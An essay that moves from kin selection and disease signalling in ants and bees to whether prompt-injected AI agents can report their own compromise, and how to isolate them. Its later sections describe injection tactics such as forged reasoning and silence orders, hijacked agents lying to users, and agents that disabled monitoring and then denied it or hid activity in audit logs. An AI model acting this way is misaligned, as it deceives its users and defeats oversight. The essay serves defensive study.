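Hamilton's rule, rB > C, predicts when a pupa should signal. Suppose that if an infected pupa stays silent and dies, it spreads enough fungus that its mother loses two offspring that would have reproduced. Suppose also that workers always destroy a pupa that signals. Let q be the pupa's chance of recovery if workers leave it alone. The pupa's relatedness to its mother is r = 0.5.

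A worker pupa will have no offspring of its own, so C = 0. If it recovers, its work might help its mother raise half an extra offspring on average. The benefit of signalling is therefore

B = 2(1 − q) − 0.5q = 2 − 2.5q

With a 10% chance of recovery, B = 1.75 and rB is about 0.88, which is above zero, so the pupa should signal. B falls to zero at q = 0.8. Even a sterile worker should not signal an infection it will probably survive, because signalling would cause the colony to lose a useful member.

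Now suppose a queen pupa would have 20 offspring if it recovered. Then C = 20q and B = 2(1 − q). With the same 10% chance of recovery, rB = 0.9 but C = 2, so it should stay silent. It should signal only if q is below 1/21, or about 5%. A queen pupa that is certain to die gives up no offspring by signaling, so it should signal as a worker would.

These numbers are invented, but one corpse can do much more harm than the loss of two offspring. In *Disease in the Society*, Loreto and Hughes (2016) put a single fungus-killed ant into small nests of *Camponotus castaneus* and let the disease run its course, and the sub-colonies collapsed.

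The value of r is less certain. Dawson and colleagues collected their ants from supercolonies, where many queens live together and workers mix across nests, so two nestmates may be hardly related. Because a sterile worker has C = 0, any positive r is enough in principle for selection to favor the signal, but that selection is weak if r is close to zero. The signal may have evolved before the supercolonies, in ancestors that lived in families.

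### When animals can afford to be honest

Hamilton's rule explains why a dying worker might signal honestly. Whether others can rely on a signal also depends on how much the sender's and receiver's interests conflict.

The biologist Amotz Zahavi argued in 1975 that a signal can be reliable because it is a handicap. A male bird with a huge tail shows that he can survive despite it, which a weak male could not. Many biologists doubted this until Alan Grafen gave it a mathematical form in *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (1990). In his model, signals stay reliable if a given level of signalling harms a poor-quality individual more than a good one, so that exaggerating does not benefit the signaller.

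Relatives need less of this protection. John Maynard Smith showed why in 1991 with the Sir Philip Sidney game, named after a wounded English soldier said to have given his water to another. One player has water, and the other may or may not badly need it. Giving the water away lowers the donor's chance of survival by d. Receiving it raises the other player's chance by a if the need is great and by a smaller amount, b, if it is not. Asking for it lowers the asker's chance by c, and the players' relatedness is r.

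The donor should give only to a player in great need if

rb < d < ra

A player with little need gains b by asking, but loses c and also harms a relative, which counts as a further loss of rd. It stays quiet if c > b − rd. A player in great need gains a by asking, so it should ask if c < a − rd. Honest signalling is stable when all these conditions hold.

Suppose d = 0.3, a = 0.8 and b = 0.25. With r = 0.5, asking must cost more than 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10 to discourage false requests. With r = 0.75, a cost just above 0.025 is enough. If the water is worth only b = 0.1 to a player with little need, the threshold at r = 0.5 falls to −0.05. Honesty then needs no cost, because the harm a false request does to the relative, weighted by r, exceeds the benefit to the one asking.

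Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann pointed out in 1997 that honest signalling can be stable and still leave both players worse off than if neither had signalled, because producing the signals can use up the gains. Signals that take little effort to produce avoid this waste between relatives.

An ant pupa in effect asks for its own destruction, so a healthy pupa has no reason to fake the signal. The temptation is to stay silent while sick. In the example above, a sterile worker pupa and its nestmates both gain from the signal whenever q is below 80%, and they have no conflict. For a queen pupa there is some conflict. If all the workers are her full sisters, with relatedness 0.75, they gain by destroying her when

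0.5 × 2(1 − q) > 0.75 × 20q

which means q below 1/16, or about 6%. She gains from signalling only below 5%, so the two sides disagree over a very narrow range. If the workers are mostly half-sisters, with relatedness 0.25, they gain by destroying her when q is below 17%. She would then have a reason to hide any infection that left her a chance of recovery between 5% and 17%.

### Adult ants that leave to die

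Unlike a pupa, an adult ant can walk away from the nest. Heinze and Walter (2010) studied this in *Moribund Ants Leave Their Nests to Die in Social Isolation*, using *Temnothorax unifasciatus*, a tiny ant whose colonies each consist of one queen and her offspring. They exposed workers to a deadly fungus, and most of those that died of it had left the nest hours or days earlier and did not return (described in Chapuisat's commentary, *Social Evolution*).

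The fungus might have driven the infected workers out of the nest, since parasites can change a host's behaviour in ways that help the parasite spread. Heinze and Walter therefore shortened other workers' lives with carbon dioxide, which involves no parasite. The great majority of those that died early also left the nest before dying. Workers that died of unknown causes in undisturbed colonies did the same.

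Worker ants exposed to carbon dioxide also died sooner if they left the nest than if the researchers kept them inside. This is good evidence that their leaving is altruistic, whereas some sick insects go outside for their own benefit. Bumblebees that carry fly larvae, for example, live longer if they spend the night in the cold, which slows the larvae's growth.

It is less certain that the behaviour evolved to prevent disease. Chapuisat points out that biologists know little about what kills ants in the wild, and that a dying animal might also leave to save its group scarce food. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare how much disease harms a colony when ants die inside the nest and when they die outside it.

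*Queens stay, workers leave* (Giehr and Heinze, 2018) compared workers with queens in a related ant. After exposure to the fungus, 158 of 196 workers and six of eight queens died. The paper reports that all 158 workers left the nest before dying, while all six queens stayed (p < 0.0001). The count of workers that left may be slightly too high, because the researchers saw only 38 infected workers dying outside, and untreated workers sometimes carried corpses out.

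Workers that laid eggs left too, although the researchers had expected them to stay. Their leaving fits Hamilton's rule if a dying worker has no more offspring to lose, but in that case a dying queen should leave as well. She may stay because a colony without its only queen has little future to protect. She might also stay to lay as many eggs as possible before she dies, but in this experiment egg-laying fell.

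Dying ants may also call for help less. In *Moribund Ants Do Not Call for Help*, Miler (2016) found that ants caught by antlions, insect larvae that trap prey in sand, received help less often if they had less time to live. Their rescuers also started later and gave up sooner. The dying ants may have called less, or the rescuers may have noticed their condition.

### Does feeling sick protect relatives?

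Sick mammals and birds also withdraw from company, move less, eat less and lose interest in mating. The host's own immune and nervous systems produce these changes, so they are not just damage caused by the pathogen. Shakhar and Shakhar (2015), in *Why Do We Feel Sick When Infected*, propose that such behaviour evolved partly because it protects relatives from infection. They call this the Eyam hypothesis, after an English village that isolated itself during a plague outbreak in 1666.

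The argument is that sick individuals have less contact with others and contaminate less of the shared food and water, which slows the spread of disease. If neighbours are often relatives, selection can then favour this behaviour even when it harms the sick individual.

The main rival explanation, which Benjamin Hart proposed in 1988, is that sickness behaviour helps the patient by saving energy for fever, which fights infection. Shakhar and Shakhar reply that people often feel tired and ill without a fever, and that loss of appetite deprives the body of energy a fever needs. Animals that stop grooming also lose insulation, so they need more energy to maintain a fever.

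These replies weaken Hart's version but do not show that the benefit goes to relatives. In a 1979 experiment, mice with a bacterial infection died at high rates when researchers force-fed them, so loss of appetite may help the sick animal directly. Shakhar and Shakhar consider this a largely isolated result. They also acknowledge that nobody had directly tested their own hypothesis.

This explanation works only if animals are more closely related to their companions than to the rest of the population, which is not true of every species. Timing is also a problem, because withdrawal protects others only while the animal is contagious. For influenza, estimates of how much of the infectious period overlaps with symptoms range from 50 to 90%.

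Many sick animals also suppress their symptoms around others. Dawson and colleagues interpret this as a way to avoid exclusion or attack, and note that the conflict is weaker among relatives. Such suppression fits the Eyam hypothesis if animals hide their symptoms mainly from non-relatives. Shakhar and Shakhar suggest comparing closely related species that do and do not live in family groups. They also predict that more dangerous and more contagious diseases should cause stronger withdrawal.

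### When the parasite changes the message

In the cases so far, the host's behaviour has helped its own genes. But a parasite can also gain by changing how its host behaves or smells. Rabies makes dogs fearless and likely to bite, which carries the virus to new hosts.

A honeybee virus may exploit the way colonies recognise their members. In *Honey bee virus causes context-dependent changes in host social behavior*, Geffre and her colleagues (2020) studied Israeli acute paralysis virus, which bees can catch through close contact. They gave some bees the live virus and others a piece of viral genetic material that triggers the immune system but cannot cause an infection. Any change found only in the first group is more likely to come from the virus itself than from the immune response.

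Inside their own colony, both groups had fewer social contacts. The researchers tracked about 900 tagged bees in each of three colonies and recorded mouth-to-mouth food sharing, which can transmit the virus. Infected bees took part about half as often as healthy bees, according to a *Science* news story republished by Teknoscienze. They moved around at least as much as healthy bees, so weakness does not explain the difference. In small groups, nestmates touched sick bees with their antennae as often as healthy ones but shared less food with them, which suggests that the nestmates recognised a cue of illness.

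Guards at the entrance to a foreign colony often attacked the immune-stimulated bees. But they attacked infected bees even less than they attacked healthy strangers, as Geffre and Dolezal (2021) explain in *How can a pathogen subvert honey bee social behaviors*. The guards admitted about 30% of infected bees and 15% of healthy ones.

Guard bees recognise strangers partly by their surface hydrocarbons, the same family of compounds that ant pupae use to signal. Infected, immune-stimulated and healthy bees each had a different mixture of these compounds. Infected bees were also more submissive and offered the guards more food. The researchers have not shown which of these changes leads the guards to admit infected bees, or how the virus causes them. If the smell is responsible, the virus gets in by changing a signal that normally helps the colony keep strangers out, much as an attacker might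 write a compromised AI agent's report about itself.

*A virus that changes bee behaviour*, a post on the beekeeping blog The Apiarist, objects that nobody measured whether the virus spread. It also argues that the guards' behaviour is mainly what changes, not the infected bee's. The food-sharing and submissiveness count against this second point, but the first is important because an infected bee that gets into a new colony may still fail to start an outbreak there.

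A later study of the same virus, *The effect of Israeli acute paralysis virus infection* (Taylor and Dolezal, 2024), found no sign of a defensive response in brood care. Taylor and Dolezal infected none, half or all of the nurse bees in small groups and found no collective reduction in care. In the mixed groups, exposed bees interacted with the larva more than unexposed bees did. This could help the virus reach the young, but the extra contact alone does not show that the virus evolved to cause it.

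Beekeeping may have made deception at the hive entrance more beneficial to the virus. Wild colonies live far apart, so a sick bee seldom reaches another colony, but beekeepers often place dozens of hives side by side, where bees regularly return to the wrong one.

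## Whether a compromised AI agent can report itself

A compromised AI agent is in a worse position to report itself than an infected ant pupa, because the model that would write the report has also been reading the attacker's text. As far as anyone knows, the fungus inside a pupa has no control over the smell that signals its infection.

Self-report would still be useful. The agent has the user's request, the suspicious text and its own reasoning together in one context, while an outside detector has access to the agent's messages and actions. The agent need not have its own interest in staying connected, so a designer can ask it to report itself even if it would then be replaced. It could also report before doing any harm, whereas a detector that monitors actions can't flag the agent until it does something suspicious.

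Self-reporting may fail because an attacker can add an instruction to keep quiet. The agent may also not realize it has anything to report, since an injection works by looking like a legitimate request. How much these problems matter depends on whether the agent has noticed and refused the injection, has already followed it, or has adopted the attacker's goal as its own.

### How much time there is to report

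Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, measured when an agent decides to follow an injection. They used AgentDojo, a test environment of simulated office tasks, and mainly a small open model, Qwen3-8B. When the model obeyed the injection with its reasoning switched off, it acted in the same step in which it read the text in 29% of banking runs and 66% of runs on the chat program Slack. An agent that acts this fast has no later step in which to raise an alarm.

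The researchers then replayed each run up to the point where the agent reads the injection, and reran the rest four or eight times. They calculated

V = Var[p(s)] / (ȳ(1 − ȳ))

Here p(s) is the chance that the agent obeys from starting point s, and ȳ is the average of p(s) over all starting points. If there are two starting points, and the agent always obeys from one and never from the other, then ȳ is 0.5, the variance is 0.25 and V is 1, so the outcome was determined at the moment of reading. If it obeys half the time from both, V is 0 and the outcome depends only on what happens afterwards.

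V was 0.91 without reasoning and 0.62 with it. A reasoning agent that has just read an injection therefore often has not yet decided what it will do, and a question such as "will you follow this?" may not yet have a true answer. The decision forms gradually. In the banking tasks, the first 30% of the reasoning settled 36% of what was still undecided, and the first 70% settled 62%.

Reasoning leaves an agent more time to report itself, but it doesn't always make the agent safer. It made Qwen3 less likely to obey injections, but it made Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Nemotron model more likely to obey them.

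### Noticing an injection and refusing it

The best evidence for self-report comes from agents that never obey the malicious instructions. In one of the *Mind Viruses* transcripts, Papadopoulos and colleagues had planted a payload in the start-up file of Claude Sonnet 4.6, with instructions to ask its partner about a modified programming tool and press the partner to install it. Sonnet instead told the partner what the file contained, pointed out that the text used false urgency, and called it a self-propagating worm. This report is about as good as one can be, since it gives the payload's location, its instructions and how it spreads.

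Gemini 3.1 Pro also refused a payload and explained why, but only to the agent that had sent it, because there was no one else in the experiment it could tell. In a real population, a refusal that reaches only the compromised sender may do little good.

Some agents note an attack only in their private reasoning. In one run from *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks, the agent observes that a data file contains a "social engineering attempt" to make it enable remote login. That agent is safe, but unless it tells someone, the file stays in place and the next agent to open it may be less careful.

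A plain instruction might fix this. Vaid told agents to explain if they could not complete a task, and Claude Opus 5.5 reliably reported the faulty test. A similar instruction about injections would be easy to try.

An agent can also notice an attack and then stop recognizing it. Ye and colleagues hid commands to upload secret files in copies of Wikipedia pages, and in one version added a paragraph imitating the agent's reasoning. The user's request had warned the agent about malicious injections. In their walkthrough, the agent first noted that uploading secrets was not allowed, then accepted the forged reasoning and uploaded them. A report sent when the agent first had doubts would have warned its owner, but by the end of the task it might no longer have had any.

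### What hijacked agents tell their users

An agent that has followed a prompt injection still has to reply to its user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that took this reply into account. The company Gray Swan AI ran the competition with several AI developers and government institutes, and 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios.

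To succeed in most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent commit a specified harmful act and give a visible reply that showed no sign of the attack. Software checked the act, and a second model checked the reply. Some scenarios also required a false explanation. In one, a user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review, and the injection tells the assistant to post a one-star review and say that the five-star review is up.

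About 3.2% of attempts succeeded. The table gives the figures for four of the models.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Harmful acts with a reply that also passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 24% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro committed the harmful act in about 16% of attempts, and 53% of that gives the 8.5% in the table. The Claude models that were harder to hijack were also worse at hiding the hijacking, but this pattern did not hold across developers. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite resisted attacks better than the older Nova 1 Premier, but its harmful acts more often came with a passing reply.

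The remaining 47 to 76% were not all self-reports, because a reply could also fail if the agent sounded hesitant or committed the act without giving the false explanation. The share of hijacked agents that plainly warned their users must be lower, but the competition did not measure it separately. Conditions also favoured the attackers, who could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which act to aim for. The models date from 2025, and most ran with their reasoning switched off.

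About 44% of attempts told the agent to act silently, and these succeeded 3.0% of the time, no better than average. Attempts that dictated the wording of the reply, and so did not rely on the agent to invent a cover story, did slightly better, at 3.9%. Those with forged reasoning did best, at 4.3%. Participants chose their own tactics, so these differences may come from who used each tactic.

*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) reports a similar result from a small test of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra. One of 43 attacks succeeded, and the agent did not disclose it to the user, but one case gives almost no information about how often this happens. More important here, the paper found that the measured success rate of attacks depended heavily on how success was defined. The rate was 21.7% when an experiment counted any use of a certain tool as a success, and 1.2% when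 it checked what the agent had done with the tool. The first method would have made many agents that truthfully said nothing was wrong appear to be lying.

### Agents that do not know, and one that denied it

A hijacked agent can give a sincere account that leaves out the attack. In another run from *INFUSE*, GPT-4o-mini had to remove weak encryption from a software project. The output of its first command contained a fake audit requirement to check the project's cloud credentials. In its reasoning, the agent described this check as a necessary part of the job. It copied the credentials into a project file, then resumed work on the encryption. If someone had asked whether it was compromised, it might well have said no in good faith.

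An agent that misunderstands an attack can still reveal it. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes sample replies from an agent that had read an injected order to create a folder in a protected system directory. One reply asks the user whether to go ahead, as if the order were legitimate. Another lists the order as an "intermediate requirement" still to be done. Neither reply is a warning, but a user who reads either one could notice that something is wrong. It is therefore better to ask an agent what it did, and on whose instructions, than to ask whether an attacker has hijacked it.

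Someone has to check what an agent reports about itself. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a system for reviewing agents' actions, warns its reviewing model that agents sometimes follow an instruction in something they have read and claim the details came from the user.

Agents can also give false answers when no attacker is involved. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI discovered that an agent moving a program had removed the program's monitoring to match a reference version. The agent then told its user it had not done so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation for the behaviour. The agent may have misremembered or been covering up, and its user could not have told which from the answer alone.

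### Training models to confess

In December 2025, OpenAI described a way to train models to admit when they break rules. As ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* explains, the researchers trained GPT-5 on ordinary tasks by rewarding good results. In a quarter of cases, the model also had to report after the task whether it had complied with OpenAI's safety policy. Confessing carried no penalty, so the model had no reason to hide a violation to protect its task score.

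According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest*, the probability that the model broke a rule and then failed to confess was about 4.4%, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. The share of violations it left unconfessed depends on how often it broke the rules. That share would be about 9% if it broke them in half of all runs, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth. A more informative figure is that the model confessed to nearly 90% of violations in some of the tests for hacking.

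These results are encouraging for agents that go wrong by themselves, like those that cheated in Vaid's teams. Such an agent knows the rule it broke, and no attacker is telling it what to say. But a hijacked agent still has the attacker's payload in its context when it writes the confession, and the payload can include instructions for the confession too. If the agent mistook the injection for its user's request, it also doesn't know that it has a violation to confess.

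The tests aimed to provoke rule-breaking, not to pressure the model to lie about it afterwards. A model that would have confessed anyway may learn from the training to write more thorough reports without becoming more honest under pressure. To find out whether confession training helps with injections, researchers would have to hijack a trained model with a payload that includes an instruction to stay silent, then ask for the confession.

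### When the agent has adopted the goal

A persuaded agent may talk openly about what it is doing. Coral, the agent that passed on a cryptocurrency advertisement, told Quake where its instructions came from and offered to show the whole text. It also said that the text used pressure tactics and that it had chosen to continue anyway. Coral did not regard itself as compromised, so it saw nothing to confess. An owner who asked it to list its standing instructions would probably have found the payload at once.

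Questioning agents does not always work so well. Papadopoulos and colleagues considered measuring adoption in their team experiments by questioning the agents afterwards, but found the answers too noisy and scored the agents' memory files instead. They used indirect questions in the chains of paired agents. When asked for tips on shutting down a fleet of outdated AI agents, one agent carrying the AI-welfare payload replied that it was the wrong one to ask, because it had just read files about a covenant between minds.

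The researchers had selected those payloads partly by how clearly the carriers' answers revealed the ideology, so the experiment favoured payloads that agents disclose. An attacker could instead select payloads that agents conceal. Some agents in the team experiments already showed signs of concealment. One had taken up AI dominance, and its notes describe disguising the group's activity in audit logs as routine maintenance. This may have been partly role-play, but an owner could hardly rely on that agent's answers.

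Agents whose start-up files warned them about self-spreading ideas persuaded some carriers to rewrite their own files. One former carrier recorded that its partner had detected the payload, and advised its future self to assume that its files could be compromised. The report was detailed and apparently honest, but the agent wrote it only after a healthy agent had detected the problem.

### A channel the payload cannot reach

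If an agent's good faith is uncertain, a designer can at least make it harder for a payload to suppress or alter a report. In OpenAI's other incident, on October 3, an agent switched off automatic alerts to the security team while doing a repair. It had earlier been told not to send messages during a search of Slack, and it applied that instruction to the alerts. The Korea Times reports that OpenAI has seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off. None of these cases required an attacker, and an agent with permission to close a reporting channel may close it by mistake.

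The software that runs the agent should therefore control the channel. It could request a report at fixed points, such as after the agent reads each outside document, and store the answer in a record that the agent can add to but not edit. A missing report would trigger an alarm. In the case from Ye and colleagues, such a record might have preserved the agent's first doubt even after the forged reasoning led the agent to dismiss it. If the software also attached the agent's identity to each report, no other agent could file one in its name.

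This is still a proposal. It would protect the delivery of a report but not its accuracy, because the agent would still write the report with the payload in its context.

### Questions from a clean copy

An owner can give the log to a separate model that took no part in the task. Agent-Sentry does something similar before risky actions. Its reviewer receives the user's original request and the proposed action. For each detail of the action, it also sees which tool supplied it and an excerpt of what that tool returned. The reviewer can therefore see that an account number came from an email, even if the agent says otherwise. A payload in the excerpt can still fool the reviewer, as it can any inspector.

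Jia and colleagues tested how well a second model can predict, from an agent's unfinished reasoning, whether the agent will obey an injected instruction. They estimated the best possible score by resampling the rest of the run from the same point. The cheaper models fell clearly short of that score in all 15 comparisons, but the stronger ones in only 3 of 18. The researchers told both groups what the injected instruction was, which a real monitor would not know.

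Another of their methods runs the agent forward four times from its current state and has a judge look at the actions each copy takes. It needs no such hint and doesn't question the agent. With GPT-5 as the judge, its score was never clearly below the best possible. An owner can therefore find out what an agent is likely to do without trusting what it says, but has to run it several extra times. Looking more than one turn ahead also requires a safe replica of the agent's tools for the copies to use.

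Reviewers can also disrupt harmless work. When Shaw added a model to judge each of GPT-5.6 Terra's actions, 11.5% of harmless tasks then failed. Security did not improve, but the test could hardly have shown an improvement because there was only one successful attack to prevent.

### Cues the agent does not choose to give

An agent's written reasoning can serve as a cue even if the agent never intends to report anything. A payload cannot easily tell the model how to change its internal activity, but in experiments by Jia and colleagues, probes of that activity did not reveal the agent's decision any earlier than the text did. The probes mostly picked up how risky the situation was rather than what the agent would do in that particular run.

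Training could also weaken this cue, as selection can in animals. If developers penalise any reasoning that a monitor flags, the model may learn to obey injections without first writing anything suspicious. This is a reason to use the reasoning for detection but not for scoring the model in training. An outside owner may have no access to the reasoning, since some providers, including Google with Gemini 2.5 Flash, do not release it in full.

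### Rewards that do not teach silence

Training can accidentally discourage reports. An agent that scores 1 for finishing a task and 0 for stopping to report a compromise will learn not to report. Now suppose a correct report scores w and a mistaken one scores 0. If the agent's chance of being compromised is q, reporting has the higher expected score when q × w > 1. With w = 2, the agent should report when q is above 50%. With w = 10, the threshold falls to 10%, and most reports near it would be false alarms.

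Scoring the report separately from the task, as in confession training, avoids this trade-off. The designer can reward an accurate report, including an accurate "nothing happened", without making the agent give up its reward for the task. OpenAI has tested separate scoring for a model's own violations. Using it for injections, in a population where reports lead to isolation, is still only an idea. Rewards given in training also cannot guarantee accurate reports from an agent that now follows someone else's instructions.

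### Where the ant parallel breaks down

Agents that share an owner have even less reason than sterile workers to hide that they are compromised, so in this respect common ownership is a stronger basis for honesty than kinship.

But kinship explains only why a sender would want to be honest, and a hijacked agent is not acting on what its owner wants. It is more like a virus-carrying honeybee that gets past a foreign colony's guards. The conditions that keep signals honest among relatives are missing, because the attacker shares no interest with the population and can write a false "all clear" without effort.

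An admission can still be informative when a denial is not. Suppose 5% of agents are compromised, 30% of those admit it when asked, and 1% of healthy agents wrongly say that they are compromised. The probability that an agent is compromised after it admits to it is

0.05 × 0.3 / (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 61%

When an agent denies being compromised, the probability that it is compromised falls only from 5% to about 3.6%. The owner should act on admissions and largely ignore denials, at least until attackers learn to exploit this policy with false reports.

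The parallel also fails for members that resist. A pupa that is likely to recover should not signal, because the signal would get it killed. An agent that has refused an injection has good reason to report it, since the report shows others the payload and need not lead to the agent's isolation.

### Different owners, different incentives

When one owner runs all the agents, that owner suffers all the harm from an outbreak and so gets the full benefit of an early warning. In an open network, a company that reports its own compromised agent may lose customers, face claims for damages and have its agent cut off, while most of the benefit goes to others.

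The company's choice resembles Hamilton's rule. Let B be what a warning saves the whole network, s the share of this that the company itself receives, and C the cost of reporting. If the network fines companies F for hiding a compromise and discovers it with probability d, reporting pays when

sB + dF > C

Suppose a warning saves $100,000 and costs the company $20,000. With no fines, the company reports only if it receives more than 20% of the benefit. If it receives 5% and the network discovers a quarter of hidden compromises, the fine for hiding one has to exceed $60,000. Better records of which agent said what to whom would help the network discover more of them, so a smaller fine would be enough.

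Lowering C, the cost of reporting, may be easier than collecting fines. If the platform's operator cut that cost to $4,000 by keeping reports confidential and reconnecting cleaned agents quickly, the same company would report even without a fine. These figures are invented, and the argument assumes that the owner knows about the compromise. An owner who fears the cost may choose not to look for a compromise, or may instruct its agent never to mention security problems to outsiders. Other agents cannot tell from the silence whether the owner or an attacker ordered it.

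Other owners are most willing to share reports of injections their agents refused, because they don't have to admit fault. A company loses little by passing on a payload its agent has spotted, and it may receive payloads that other companies' agents have caught.

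## Isolating compromised agents and restoring them

An alarm or an honest report is useful only if someone then stops the spread. Ant colonies do this partly by changing which ants meet, and they start before any ant falls ill.

### How ants change their contacts

In *Social network plasticity decreases disease transmission in a eusocial insect*, Stroeymeyt, Grasse and colleagues (2018) tagged the ants in 22 colonies of the black garden ant *Lasius niger* and used software to record their physical contacts. They then treated 10% of each colony's workers, all foragers, which work outside the nest. In 11 colonies, the foragers received spores of *Metarhizium brunneum*, the fungus from the pupa experiments. In the other 11, they received a control liquid. After a two-hour pause, the researchers resumed tracking for 24 hours.

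The tracking ended before the fungus could get through any ant's skin, so any change in behaviour was the ants' own response, not a symptom of infection or manipulation by the fungus.

Both exposed and untreated foragers spent more time outside and kept further from the rest of the colony. Nurses, the workers that look after the brood, stayed closer to it and moved it deeper into the nest. As a result, the contact network split more clearly into separate groups.

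The researchers simulated how spores would spread through the networks recorded before and after the treatment. The changes made untreated ants less likely to pick up spores and reduced the number they received. Queens and nurses became less likely to receive a high dose and more likely to receive a low one, which rarely kills and can help an ant resist the same fungus later.

The reduction comes from the simulation. Stroeymeyt and colleagues measured the spores on each ant in the exposed colonies, and the simulation predicted those measurements well. But they had no comparison colony in which exposed ants did not change their behaviour. In 11 other colonies they followed for nine days, the fungus killed proportionally more untreated foragers than nurses, and every queen survived.

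Colonies also have some protection before a pathogen arrives. In all 22 colonies, the ants that spent the most time outside had the fewest contacts inside. A simulated outbreak that began with one of these ants spread more slowly and reached fewer ants than one that began with a nurse.

### How ants change their nests

Leckie, Sinha Andon and colleagues (2025) found in *Architectural immunity* that the same species also digs differently after exposure. They let 20 groups of 180 ants dig in jars of soil for a day, then added 20 more ants to each jar. In half of the jars, the newcomers carried fungal spores. The researchers scanned the nests in three dimensions over the next six days.

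Ant groups exposed to a pathogen dug faster and put their chambers in less central places. Their nest entrances were 0.62 cm farther apart on average, according to Science News' *Ants changed the architecture of their nests when exposed to a pathogen*, which covered an early version of the study. In simulations, ants in these nests received fewer lethal doses.

Leckie told Popular Science in *Ants ‘social distance’ during a pandemic* that the new layout had only a small effect by itself. But when exposed ants kept to themselves, this reduced transmission more in the altered nests than in ordinary ones. Leckie suggests that ants do not always build this way because they also need to move food and information quickly.

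Some social insects respond to disease with more contact instead of isolating themselves, as *Immune challenges increase network centrality in a queenless ant* found. Grooming may be part of the reason, since it removes infectious particles from a nestmate but requires touching it. *Honey bees increase social distancing when facing the ectoparasite Varroa destructor* found that infested colonies as a whole distanced more, but that young bees carrying the mite were more central among bees of their own age.

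Two features of the black garden ant's defence carry over to AI agents. An owner can limit the internal contacts of agents that deal with the outside world, and can restrict an agent as soon as it has been exposed, without waiting for signs of compromise. The benefit of smaller doses carries over less well, because an ant may survive a tenth of the spores, while a single complete copy of a payload can be enough to compromise an agent.

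### Separating agents before an attack

Owners may believe that their agents are separate when they are not, as with the mini-SWE-agent test runs that shared a network. Wu and colleagues at Tencent, who audited 14 deployments of agent tests, tried to fix this by setting the receiving run's network to "none". Their markers stopped arriving, and the run could still do its local work.

Besides the shared network, shared folders and accounts were a problem. When the test SWE-bench Pro scored two attempts at one task, both used the same working folder, so one attempt could overwrite the other's files. Some browser tests used shared websites and accounts, where one agent could leave text for another, even one whose run started after the first had ended. Wu and colleagues recommend writing a fresh marker in one run and checking whether any other run, including a later one, can read it.

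Owners can also apply *least privilege*, which means giving each agent only the permissions its job requires. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* tested this on six agents that analysed financial documents. The agent that searched documents could not run code, and the agent that ran code could not open the compliance databases. Software outside the agents enforced these roles and stopped every attempt in the test to use a forbidden tool. But the roles did not make compromised agents less likely to compromise others, since 31% of injections between agents still succeeded, the same share as before.

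*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also favours limits enforced by software over limits written in the agent's prompt. If an agent is hijacked and ignores its prompt, it still cannot use a password it was never given.

An owner who wants to contain an outbreak should cut messaging first. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) switched off permissions one at a time in an open-source agent program. Removing messaging stopped the payload from spreading, though it survived in the agent's files, while removing file writing stopped it from surviving but not from spreading. Removing both permissions prevented both survival and spread, but left an agent that could hardly do its job.

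### What a signature proves

Agents that must exchange messages can sign them. Each agent's software holds a private key, a secret number it uses to compute a short code for every message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the code came from that agent and that nobody has changed the message since.

In the six-agent test, each signed message also recorded its *provenance*, meaning the agent that wrote it, the task it belonged to and all earlier contributors. Agents set aside any message without a valid signature. This cut the success rate of injections between agents from 31% to 2.8% and added about three milliseconds per message. The test used models from 2024 and a fixed set of 50 payloads for each route of attack, so it does not show how well signing would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

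A signature cannot stop a legitimate agent that an attacker has hijacked, because it identifies who sent a message but not whose instructions the sender was following. In the invoice example, the mail agent itself writes the fraudulent request and its software signs it like any other, so the payment agent finds the signature valid.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* correctly argues that injected instructions cannot forge a signature, but a hijacked agent that holds a valid key does not need to forge one. The paper does not explain how signing would block such an agent, so the 2.8% is probably best read as a result for forged and unsigned messages. Wu and colleagues point out more generally that checking a sender's identity is not enough, because a recognised sender may be compromised.

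The provenance record can help where the signature fails. If it shows that a payment request began with an email from outside, the payment agent's software can hold the request until a person approves it. The software has to write the record, because a hijacked agent could leave the email out.

### What to cut after an alarm

Once a detector has raised an alarm, the owner can restrict the agent in several ways.

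| Measure | What it stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cut outgoing links | New messages to other agents | The agent can still use its tools, and others may read its files |
| Filter its messages | Payloads that the filter recognises | Reworded payloads get through |
| Revoke permissions | Payments, file changes and other tool use | The agent can persuade a colleague that still has the permission |
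| Pause the agent | Everything it would have done next | Earlier messages and files remain, and its work stops |
| Replace the agent | Further action by the compromised agent | The replacement may inherit the payload |

Filtering disrupts the team least but is also the least reliable. In the six-agent test, filters at every agent cut injections through tool outputs from 43% to 9.5%, yet made no difference to injections between agents. They also blocked 2.3% of harmless messages.

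Pausing the agent is the safest first step if the work can wait, because the owner does not have to know what the payload does. It also preserves the agent's files and conversation as evidence, which a reset could destroy. If the agent has to keep running, the measures listed by Wu and colleagues suggest a workable minimum of suspending its outgoing messages and withdrawing permission for any action it is about to take. The agent must not have access to the controls or logs.

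The effect of replacing an agent depends on what the new agent receives. Zhou and colleagues' system, INFA-GUARD, replaces a suspected attacker with a copy of the least suspicious agent, including that agent's role, memory and tools. Agents that attackers have converted stay, but a language model removes harmful content from their replies. All communication links remain in place.

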